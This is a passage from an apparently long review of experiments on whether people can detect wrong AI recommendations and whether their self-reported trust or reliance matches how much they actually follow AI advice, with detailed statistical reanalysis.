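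Take the unwarned group in the third experiment of 2026, and imagine for simplicity that it had 100 members. Each saw ten wrong labels, which makes 1,000 decisions, and the group misclassified 35% of them, or 350. On average 18.75 of the 100 noticed no errors. Suppose that every one of these people accepted all ten wrong labels, which is the most they could have done. They would account for 187.5 of the errors. The remaining 162.5 must belong to the 81.25 people who said they had detected errors, and who made 812.5 of the decisions:

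(0.35 − 0.1875) ÷ 0.8125 = 0.20

People who said they had noticed the AI's errors must therefore have misclassified at least 20% of the wrongly labelled samples on average, compared with 4% among people who worked alone. The true figure is probably higher than 20%, because the people who noticed nothing probably didn't all follow every wrong label. If they followed half of the wrong labels, the people who noticed errors must have followed about 32%.

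The 20% minimum assumes that people who didn't answer the question were much like the rest. Some answers must be missing, because 81.25% of the 84 people in the group is not a whole number. The percentage would fit 65 people out of 80, for example, or 52 out of 64. If four people gave no answer, and all four had noticed nothing and accepted every wrong label, the minimum drops to 16%. If twenty gave no answer and behaved that way, there is no minimum.

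The third experiment of 2023 avoids the problem, since 80.7% is 159 of its 197 volunteers. The same calculation gives a minimum of (0.37 − 0.193) ÷ 0.807, or about 22%, compared with 7% for people who had not yet worked with the AI. In the second experiment of 2026, the minimum is about 14% for unwarned volunteers and 11% for warned ones, but there was no unassisted group to compare them with. The second experiment of 2023 gives no minimum, because the 42% of volunteers who did not report errors by the AI could in principle have made all of the volunteers' errors.

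Even a firm 20% would be an average, and the averages in this task hide large differences between people. In the unwarned group of the third 2026 experiment, the mean error rate was 35% and the standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which is only possible if some people accepted most of the wrong labels and others accepted few or none. Everybody who noticed errors might still have accepted two wrong labels in ten, or four fifths of them might have stopped accepting wrong labels completely while one fifth accepted them all. Noticing would have protected most people very well in the second case, but everybody only partly in the first. The researchers have put their data online, so the comparison they left out may be possible.

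### Knowing how many labels are wrong without knowing which

In the second and third experiments of 2026, people who said they had detected errors also estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Their average estimates were fairly close to the true 16.7%, especially in the third experiment, where the average was 19.3% among unwarned volunteers and 20% among warned ones.

An estimate of 19.3% is nearly twelve wrong labels in 60. By the calculation above, the unwarned people who gave these estimates rejected at most about eight of the ten wrong labels on average, and the group as a whole rejected fewer than one of the fifty correct ones. So on average they probably thought more labels were wrong than they had rejected. Some may have counted labels they doubted but accepted anyway.

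The first experiment shows even more clearly that estimating an AI's error rate accurately does little to stop people following its mistakes. All the students estimated the error rate, and those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest, at 22.3%. They also misclassified the most wrongly labelled samples. Vicente and Matute note that the AI's recommendations influenced this group even though it judged the error rate quite accurately.

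The average estimates were more accurate than many of the individual ones. In the second experiment, the unwarned volunteers' estimates had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so many people were far off and their errors partly cancelled out. Anyone who picked 20% because it was a round number would also have come close by luck. The strangest average came from students who had read that 80% of the labels were correct, then put the share of wrong ones at 35%. The standard deviation in that group was 23.5 points, and a few students may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.

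### People who followed more wrong labels said so

Volunteers who all answered yes to the question about errors can still differ in their ratings of how far they followed the AI. In the three experiments of 2026, the correlation between these ratings and the number of wrongly labelled samples a person misclassified was 0.58, 0.49 and 0.545. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line.

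The 2023 paper mentions the question about basing one's answers on the AI but gives no results for it. For the second experiment, Vicente Holgado reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's ratings on this question and their errors. The ratings also correlated, at 0.46, with the errors people made once the AI was off. Among the medical students, Vicente and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71, which compares people's order on the two measures. The table shows these figures beside the correlations between errors and people's opinions of the AI. A dash again means that no figure was published.

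| Correlation of errors with | Following the AI | Finding it helpful | Finding it accurate | Trusting AI in healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, first experiment | – | 0.544 | 0.563 | 0.470 |
| 2023, second | 0.64 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.492 |
| 2023, third | – | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| Medical students | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2026, first | 0.58 | 0.46 | – | 0.37 |
| 2026, second | 0.49 | 0.43 | – | 0.35 |
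| 2026, third | 0.545 | 0.470 | 0.374 | 0.421 |

The correlations with following are higher than one might expect. A volunteer who rejected every wrong label and accepted every right one agreed with the AI on 50 of the 60 samples. That volunteer and one who accepted all 60 labels could both have said that they mostly followed the AI. Since the ratings differed between such people, they may reflect how people worked, such as whether they read the label or looked at the cells first.

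People's ratings of how much they followed the AI may also reflect a general liking for it. Except in the third experiment of 2023, people who accepted more wrong labels also found the AI more helpful and trusted medical AI more. In that third experiment, the number of wrong labels people accepted had almost no correlation with any of the three ratings. The researchers suggest that prior trust mattered less there, but that does not explain the difference.

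None of these publications reports the average rating volunteers gave for how much they followed the AI. If everybody had understated this by two points on the scale, the correlations would be the same. The correlations therefore show only that volunteers who accepted nine wrong labels tended to report following the AI more than those who accepted one, not whether they said they followed it a great deal.

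### What a "yes" is worth

None of the experiments included a group whose AI made no errors, so they don't show how many people would say they had detected errors when there were none. Asking people whether they detected any errors also hints that there were some.

People can also see errors that aren't there. In the third experiment of 2026, volunteers who worked alone misclassified 13% of the samples with 40% dark cells. The assisted groups saw correct labels on these samples but still misclassified 3% to 5% of them. Some of those answers were probably slips, but others may have come from volunteers who believed the AI was wrong. Those volunteers could answer yes to the question about errors even if they had accepted every label that was actually wrong.

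False reports of this kind would weaken the 20% minimum, because some of the people who said yes would have noticed no real error. If one in five of the people who noticed no real error said yes anyway, the minimum would fall to about 15%, and if 46% did, it would fall to zero. A rate of 46% seems high, but only a group with an error-free AI could rule it out.

In all the 2026 experiments, people were asked whether they had noticed the AI's errors only after the phase without the AI. Some may have realised during that phase, with no label to distract them, that the AI had mislabelled similar samples earlier. They could truthfully answer yes, even though they had realised too late to reject the wrong labels. The 20% therefore describes people who knew by the end that the AI had made errors, not necessarily people who knew while they were using it. Only a question asked at each label could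 have shown what they recognised at the time.

The task was also simulated and very easy. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and the online volunteers in 2026 received about £1.30, so they had little reason to check every label. A doctor with a real patient might be more careful, but would usually face harder cases. Relying on an AI that is right five times in six can be sensible for someone who would do worse alone, but the volunteers who worked without the AI got about 96% of the crucial samples right.

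## Can people tell a wrong recommendation from a right one without being told?

If people recognise that a recommendation is wrong, their behaviour should show it. They may reject the recommendation, accept it with little confidence, or take longer to decide. Most people who worked with the tissue AI said at the end that they had noticed errors, but those answers don't show whether they recognised each error as it appeared. Researchers can test this by comparing how people respond to right and wrong recommendations when nobody tells them which is which.

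### People accept wrong advice less often than right advice, but still often

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought. About two thirds could ask an AI chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on about half the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

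Those rates give a signal-detection sensitivity of about 0.62 and a criterion of about 1.14, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well, and were very willing to accept whatever the chatbot gave them. Those who asked for help were probably the least sure of the answer, which would make an error harder to spot. But the chatbot's wrong answers also stopped people from solving problems they could have solved themselves. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while people with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

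How many errors people catch depends heavily on what they need to know to spot them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as "according to the AI", but the researchers had written them and planted several kinds of error. People caught 82% of the errors in which the digits were mistyped or invented, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They could find all of these by comparing the figure with the table. When the figure was in the right place but broke one of the rules for which values count, they caught only 31%, although the rules were on the screen. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that required them to understand two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity.

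Errors did not appear to make people stop and think. People spent an average of 54 seconds checking screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds checking screens with a right one. This is weak evidence, since the tables differed in difficulty and people may reject an obvious error quickly. In a study of AI image classification, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that wrong classifications reduced people's capacity for attention, but this didn't appear to help them judge whether the classifications were right.

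### Wrong advice can make people more confident

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) looked for questions that an AI would nearly always get wrong. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because text on the internet rarely mentions them. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were given six of these questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an AI's answer.

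In the third experiment, 812 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Half of them earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
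| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

With no money at stake, people who could consult the AI were about two and a half times as confident as those who couldn't, and correct about a third as often. People without the AI declined more questions, but that doesn't fully explain their lower confidence. Even if they had rated their confidence at 0 every time they declined, their average for the questions they did answer would have been only about 36. Some people who used the AI must also have given its wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right, since people without it got 28% right.

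Someone who can't remember the film and has usually found AI reliable can reasonably be highly confident in its answer. But her confidence then reflects her opinion of AI in general, so it doesn't indicate whether this particular answer is wrong. If she were overseeing the AI and double-checked only the answers she felt unsure about, she would miss most of these errors.

Because nearly all the advice was wrong, this experiment can't show whether people would have been even more confident in right advice. Shaw and Nave's experiment gives better evidence, because chance determined how many wrong answers each person's chatbot was set to give. People with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those whose chatbot was set to be wrong more often were not significantly less confident. Each extra problem on which the chatbot was set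 to be wrong lowered confidence by an estimated 1.1 points, while the accuracy figures imply that it lowered a person's score by 5.6 percentage points (39.5 ÷ 7). Shaw and Nave asked about confidence only once, after all seven problems, so people may have doubted particular answers without lowering their overall rating.

### Paying people to be right

People might miss errors because they have no reason to look for them. In the film experiment, putting money at stake raised correct answers among people with the AI from 10% to 17%. They also consulted it slightly less, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. But they still hardly ever declined to answer, although anyone could have avoided a loss by declining all six questions. Based on the average results, people with the AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost about 8 cents.

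In case people had forgotten about the money, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded them of it before every question in their fourth experiment. Among people with the AI, correct answers rose from 11% to 16% and declined questions from 2% to 8%. In the fifth experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, having money at stake raised correct answers from 7% to 14%. Money made no real difference to accuracy among people without the AI in either experiment, so it seems to have worked mainly by making people less willing to accept the AI's answer.

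People who ignore more of the advice will do better when nearly all of it is wrong, even if they can't recognise the errors. Beck and colleagues' task also included correct recommendations, which people could wrongly reject. They offered half of their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could, and effort alone would not have taught them the rules for reporting emissions.

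In another experiment, Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback after each problem. People did better overall, but the chatbot's wrong answers still reduced their accuracy.

### An assistant that was never right

People who miss individual errors might still learn, after several, that an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right, no better than guessing.

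They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The figures below show how many people then switched to the assistant's answer. "Feedback" means that after each conversation, participants saw whether their revised answer was correct.

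| Experiment | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, without feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the researchers chose a different kind of question for the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, they used a question about which the participant had been very unsure. In the third, they used the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of people still gave up their correct answer for an assistant that had already been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant, so the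 assistant's record had no detectable effect.

When people received feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected whether they followed its advice, but it didn't help them recognise the error. Of those who had learned that their assistant was right four times, 67% followed its wrong answer on the fifth question. Only 38% did so among people whose assistant had been equally good but who received no feedback. The feedback was accurate, but relying on it misled people. The same could happen to an overseer who learns that an AI is nearly always right.

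In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, some people talked to an AI and others to another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of those talking to an AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those talking to a person. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained.

### What people said about the bad assistant

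After the fifth conversation, participants answered several questions about the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7, including how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation and how often it had said things that were wrong.

| Experiment and assistant's record | Would follow it in a real situation | How often it was wrong | Switched to its answer in fifth conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
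| First (feedback), always right | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| First, right half the time | 3.9 | 4.6 | 80% |
| First, never right | 2.5 | 5.6 | 61% |
| Second (no feedback), always right | 4.5 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Second, right half the time | 3.9 | 4.0 | 88% |
| Second, never right | 3.9 | 4.0 | 89% |

In the first experiment, people said they were unlikely to follow the advice of the assistant that was never right, but 61% had just done so. This may not be a contradiction, for two reasons. First, people had been only 21% confident in their answers to questions of this kind, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Second, people rated the assistant after learning whether their fifth answer was correct, and those who found that it had misled them again might reasonably have lowered their ratings.

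The second experiment gives better evidence that people can notice differences in accuracy without acting on them. Participants weren't told which answers were right, but they rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two. They still followed all three equally often. However, they gave the same rating to an assistant that was right half the time and one that was never right. Jones and colleagues point out that people may have based the ratings on their own behaviour. Someone who remembers disagreeing with the assistant may conclude that it was often wrong. In the third experiment, people without feedback did not rate the bad assistant's errors as significantly more frequent than the good one's.

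### What feedback supplies

Without feedback, a person can judge an adviser only against what she already believes. One way to do so is to notice how often the two of them agree. On questions with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If she is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, then:

probability of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

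| She is right on her own | Agrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Agrees with an AI that is right 45% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 63% | 48% |
| 96% | 87% | 45% |

People working alone were right about the crucial tissue samples 96% of the time. Someone that accurate would soon notice that the worse AI kept disagreeing with her. But if she were guessing, she would agree with the better and worse AIs equally often, so she couldn't use her own opinions to tell them apart. With feedback she could, because she would have the right answer to compare with the advice.

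Jones and colleagues deliberately put participants in the position of someone who is guessing. Each had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The good assistant agreed with the two right answers and the bad assistant agreed with the two wrong ones, so both agreed with the participant twice. This makes the experiment a severe test, because people who are usually right have more to go on, even without feedback.

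In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a Paderborn University study (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people either classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and with advice in another, when the researchers told them an AI was helping. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%. The published counts imply that people working alone were right about two thirds of the time. By the formula above, their answers would have matched the advice on about 63% of items at first, then 58%, 53% and 48%.

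People noticed the decline, but not immediately. Their trust ratings barely changed after the drop to 75% and fell only after the worse blocks that followed, while their distrust rose. The paper's abstract reverses these two trends, but its results and conclusion are clear. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account from the research centre behind the study, also quotes Peters saying that participants "trusted the AI less and less". The slow response fits the idea that people judged the advice by how often it matched their own opinion, since a fall in agreement from 63% to 58% is hard to notice. Peters and Scharlau didn't test that explanation, and some errors may have been obvious.

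When the advice improved again, people's trust ratings stayed down, but they performed as well with the advice as they had before the decline. Over the whole session they accepted 86% of right recommendations and 45% of wrong ones. Some of these matches were coincidence, because people would have given the same answer alone. When the advice contradicted their answer from the earlier session, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong.

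### When people know the subject

Partial knowledge can be enough to judge an adviser. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned, without feedback, which advisers were good. Someone who can't date the US Constitution may still know that 1450 is far too early. An adviser who knows nothing can't be spotted this way on a question with two plausible options, because neither answer is obviously wrong.

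Knowledge also helped in the conversations with AI assistants. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and the assistant's record could not have affected the result. When people were 50% confident in their original answer, the assistant persuaded them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. At 90% confidence, it persuaded them about 17 percentage points more often when it was right. The difference came mostly from people whose original answer was right. The assistant talked an estimated 82% of them out of that answer when they were 50% confident in it, and an estimated 60% when they were 90% confident.

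However, people can't rely on confidence alone. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Participants who said they had studied a subject gave more accurate first answers in it, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily. People more inclined to effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

The format of the advice also mattered. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line stating the assistant's answer, much like the label in the tissue task. Without feedback, they accepted 25% of the right answers that contradicted their own and 32% of the wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. In conversations, participants accepted 81% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Arguing for a wrong answer may expose its weaknesses. The assistant also conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer.

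Yet rejecting an assistant's false claims didn't make people warier of it. In the second and third experiments, people without feedback often resisted the bad assistant in the first four conversations, but in the fifth they followed it as readily as others followed the good one. Similarly, when Beck and colleagues made the first three emissions figures either all right or all wrong, the early errors didn't affect how people handled the next seven. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI is unreliable, unless somebody confirms that it was wrong.

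### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether an instruction could replace this missing confirmation. Half of their participants read that the AI's errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They accepted 44% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for participants who read a neutral description. The instructed participants also benefited slightly less from right advice, so they did marginally worse overall. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

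Warnings had worked better in two of the three experiments with the tissue AI, where volunteers who became suspicious could check the AI's answer just by looking at the cells. With a convincing photograph of a face, people who are suspicious still have to work out whether it is real.

People who are already sceptical of AI may do better. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants had completed a survey about AI a week before the task. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But they also rejected more of the right figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting the AI's suggestions in general would have improved a person's score. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same habit could easily lower it.

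## Do people who say they rely more on the AI in fact rely more?

People who report relying most on an AI may in fact rely on it most, even if they all misjudge how much. If so, an organisation could use a questionnaire to choose whose work to check. In the 2026 tissue experiments, people who said they had followed the AI more did accept more of its wrong labels, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.58. Most studies of other tasks have asked about trust instead, and the relationship has usually been weaker.

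### Trust ratings and what people did

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the grades and background of 15 second-year students and judged whether each one would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for every student and was wrong about four of them. About half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the prediction. At the end, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire, which used a five-point scale and included questions about how reliable and competent the AI seemed.

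Among the 298 people who finished, trust scores correlated only 0.25 with the agreement rate. Among the 146 people who had given first answers, trust scores also correlated 0.25 with the switch rate, which counts only initial disagreements. The two behavioural measures correlated 0.70 with each other.

A fact-checking experiment found a higher correlation, though there is reason to doubt it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) had 208 people assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was right half the time. Participants could open the two documents behind its verdict, then chose either to use the prediction or to do more research. Afterwards they rated ten statements about the AI, including "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me"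 and others about its honesty and its developers' intentions. The total score correlated 0.425 with how often people used the predictions.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, calls the same score "subjective reliance". The original paper's term, "trust", fits better because none of the ten statements is about what people did. The thesis also reports a correlation of 0.26 between this score and how often people said they had used the AI's explanations, but both measures are self-reported. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29).

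The doubt comes from the paper's separate figures for the three versions of the AI's explanations, where the correlations between trust and using the predictions were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The three groups' averages were too close together for combining the groups to turn these negative correlations into a positive one. If the minus signs are misprints, the correlations are still too small to combine into 0.425, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

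Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found no relationship at all. In the relevant experiment, 56 people in London judged whether 160 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged each pair alone, then again after seeing a face-recognition system's verdict. The system was right every time, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Mueller and colleagues measured how far people followed it with this formula:

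adherence = (accuracy with the system − accuracy alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone)

Someone whose accuracy improves from 80% to 90% has an adherence of 0.5, because she has removed half of her errors. Participants also answered ten questions about their trust in the use of AI. Their scores correlated −0.04 with adherence and had no significant correlation with any other measure, including participants' accuracy and their estimates of the system's accuracy. With only 56 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with adherence runs from about −0.30 to 0.22, so there may be a weak positive relationship that the experiment was too small to detect.

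The link with trust was stronger in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). Participants could invest up to 100,000 euros through automated investment advisers, and the amount they invested correlated 0.46 with one measure of overall trust and 0.30 with a later one. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low.

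### What a correlation of 0.5 buys

A correlation of 0.5 sounds substantial, but it still leaves many people in the wrong order. Suppose that self-reports and behaviour follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that one rises with the other along a straight line, with some scatter. Among people who rely on the AI more than the median person, the share whose own reports put them below the median is:

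share misplaced = arccos(r) ÷ π

Here r is the correlation, and arccos gives an angle in radians. For r = 0.5 the angle is π ÷ 3, so the reports misplace one third of these people. The table also shows what happens if an organisation picks the 20% of its staff who report the most reliance.

| Correlation | Above-median reliers who report below the median | Top fifth by report who are also in the top fifth by reliance |
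| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 56% |

If an organisation wanted to retrain the 20 of its 100 overseers who relied most on the AI, and questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.5 with measured reliance, picking the 20 highest scorers would find about nine of the right people, compared with four by picking at random. The questionnaire is therefore useful for deciding whom to check first, but it would be unfair to discipline someone based on their score.

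The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation and one of 0.25 for about 6%. In the student experiment, a guess of the average agreement rate for every participant would typically be off by 12.5 percentage points. Using the trust scores would reduce that error only to 12.1 points.

Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not predict reliance perfectly, because other things affect reliance too. For this reason, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated advice on avoiding collisions, predicted that trust would account for less than half of the variation in how much people depended on the automation, which means a correlation below about 0.71. Spillner and colleagues note that researchers often expect a correlation above 0.7, or sometimes 0.5, before they treat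 two measures as equivalent.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Some of the weakness may come from measurement. A person's rating depends partly on her mood, and how often she follows an AI depends partly on which cases she happens to get. In statistics, the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the chance errors in two measures are unrelated, they lower the correlation between them like this:

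observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of report × reliability of behaviour)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 between them would appear as 0.48. This weakening is called attenuation, and researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Noise in the questionnaires usually matters little. In the investment study, the first trust measure had an estimated reliability of 0.92, so correcting for its noise would raise the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.48. In the face-recognition study, the trust scale had a reliability of 0.84, and the correlation of −0.04 would stay close to zero after any reasonable correction.

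Behaviour can be much noisier, especially when people make only a few decisions. If everyone in the student experiment had had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates over 15 cases a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Most of the differences between participants could therefore have been luck, and the agreement rate's reliability could be as low as about 0.2. It is probably higher, because people were more likely to agree with the AI on some cases than on others, which reduces the variation that luck produces.

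Assuming the trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.59 if the agreement rate's reliability was 0.2, or 0.42 if it was 0.4. The correlation between trust and people's general tendency to follow the AI may therefore be considerably higher than 0.25. These calculations are rough, and recording a few more decisions per person would have helped more than any correction for unreliability.

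The tissue task measured behaviour far more reliably. In the unwarned group of the third 2026 experiment, the share of wrong labels that people accepted had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, compared with about 15 expected from chance alone. That implies a reliability of at least 0.85. The higher correlations in the tissue task may therefore be partly due to the large, consistent differences between people, as well as to the task's questions.

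### Asking about the task or about AI in general

People's answers about what they have just done should predict their behaviour better than their answers about AI in general. Someone may distrust most AI but find this system useful, or like AI but feel sure of their own judgement about faces.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. In its first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for an AI-written plan. Before each event, they rated their confidence in AI's information for planning that event. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between a participant's final plan and the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who asked for the AI's plan, those with more confidence beforehand wrote plans closer to it. The effect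 was small, with similarity about 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of confidence. General questions at the end, such as how comfortable people felt relying on AI for important tasks, did not significantly predict similarity. How often people said they used AI in daily life had a correlation of 0.16 with similarity.

The table sets the correlations side by side, starting with the question closest to what people did.

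| Study | What people reported | What they did | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue experiments, 2026 | How far they had followed the AI | Accepted wrong labels | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| *Formal verification for robo-advisors* | Overall trust | Invested money | 0.46 and 0.30 |
| Warren and colleagues | Trust in the AI they had used | Used its predictions | 0.425 (doubtful) |
| Spillner and colleagues | Trust in the AI they had used | Agreed with it, or switched to its answer | 0.25 for both |
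| Tissue experiments, 2026 | Trust in AI in healthcare | Accepted wrong labels | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | How often they use AI | Wrote a plan similar to the AI's | 0.16 |
| Mueller and colleagues | Trust in the use of AI | Corrected errors with the system's help | −0.04 |

The order is roughly as expected, but the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures of behaviour. A fairer test compares two questions put to the same people. In all five tissue experiments with figures for both questions, including the one with medical students, ratings of having followed the AI correlated more strongly with errors than trust in medical AI did, by 0.12 to 0.21. This is decent evidence that it helps to ask people what they did in the task, though it comes from one task and one research group.

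The wording of a question can matter even when the adviser is the same. In a study by Jones and colleagues, some participants took advice from other people. Their estimates of how often the adviser was wrong correlated with the adviser's record, but their ratings of the adviser's reliability did not.

The used-car experiment should have allowed another test. Mishra and colleagues asked all 240 participants "How much did the AI influence your decisions?", on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded whether each followed the AI on 16 listings. They do not report whether people who gave higher ratings followed it more often. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because participants gave no answers of their own before seeing the AI's advice.

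Questions asked after a task have another problem, because using an AI can change what people think of it. In Colombatto and colleagues' second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in the AI. A high rating at the end may therefore partly result from using the advice. The rating can still help identify who relied on the AI during the task, but it may predict future reliance less well than it appears to.

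### When reliance changes and trust does not

Organisations may also want to compare groups, or the same group over time, but trust ratings can miss the differences. In the student experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw it straight away, but they did not report more trust overall. Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the AI about as much as everyone else.

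*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes an experiment in which the automation became more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. People answered, saw the automation's advice and answered again. They came to depend on it more when it improved and less when it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change.

### The right order and the wrong amount

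People's reports of their reliance could correlate perfectly with their measured reliance and still be too high or too low. Suppose five people each disagree with an AI ten times, and afterwards say how often they switched to its answer. The table gives two possible sets of reports.

| Person | Times she switched | First set of reports | Second set of reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 8 |
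| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In the first set, each person reports half of her true number. The correlation with behaviour is 1, so an organisation could use these reports to find the person who relies most on the AI, but it would underestimate by half how often its staff defer to the AI. In the second set, the average is right but the correlation is 0, so the organisation would learn how much the team relies on the AI on average, but not who needs help.

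Jones and colleagues' first experiment showed something like the first pattern, though across groups instead of individuals. People gave the assistant that was never right the lowest reliability rating and followed it least. But it would be hard to guess how often people switched answers from their ratings. That assistant's average rating was 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of people had just switched to its answer. In the student experiment, the average trust score was 3.22 out of 5, and people switched in 35% of disagreements. To find out whether people understate their reliance, researchers have to ask for it in units they can also observe, such as the number of times a person changed her answer.

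## Do people know how far the advice changed their judgement?

People can say how often they switched to an AI's answer only if they first gave an answer of their own. Otherwise, researchers have to ask them what they would have decided without the advice. Researchers can't check any one person's report, but if they assign the advice at random, they can test the reports of a whole group.

### A chatbot that argued both ways

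Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether sacrificing one person to save five is right (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Its answers supported the sacrifice in some conversations and opposed it in others, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers used three answers from each side as advice in an experiment.

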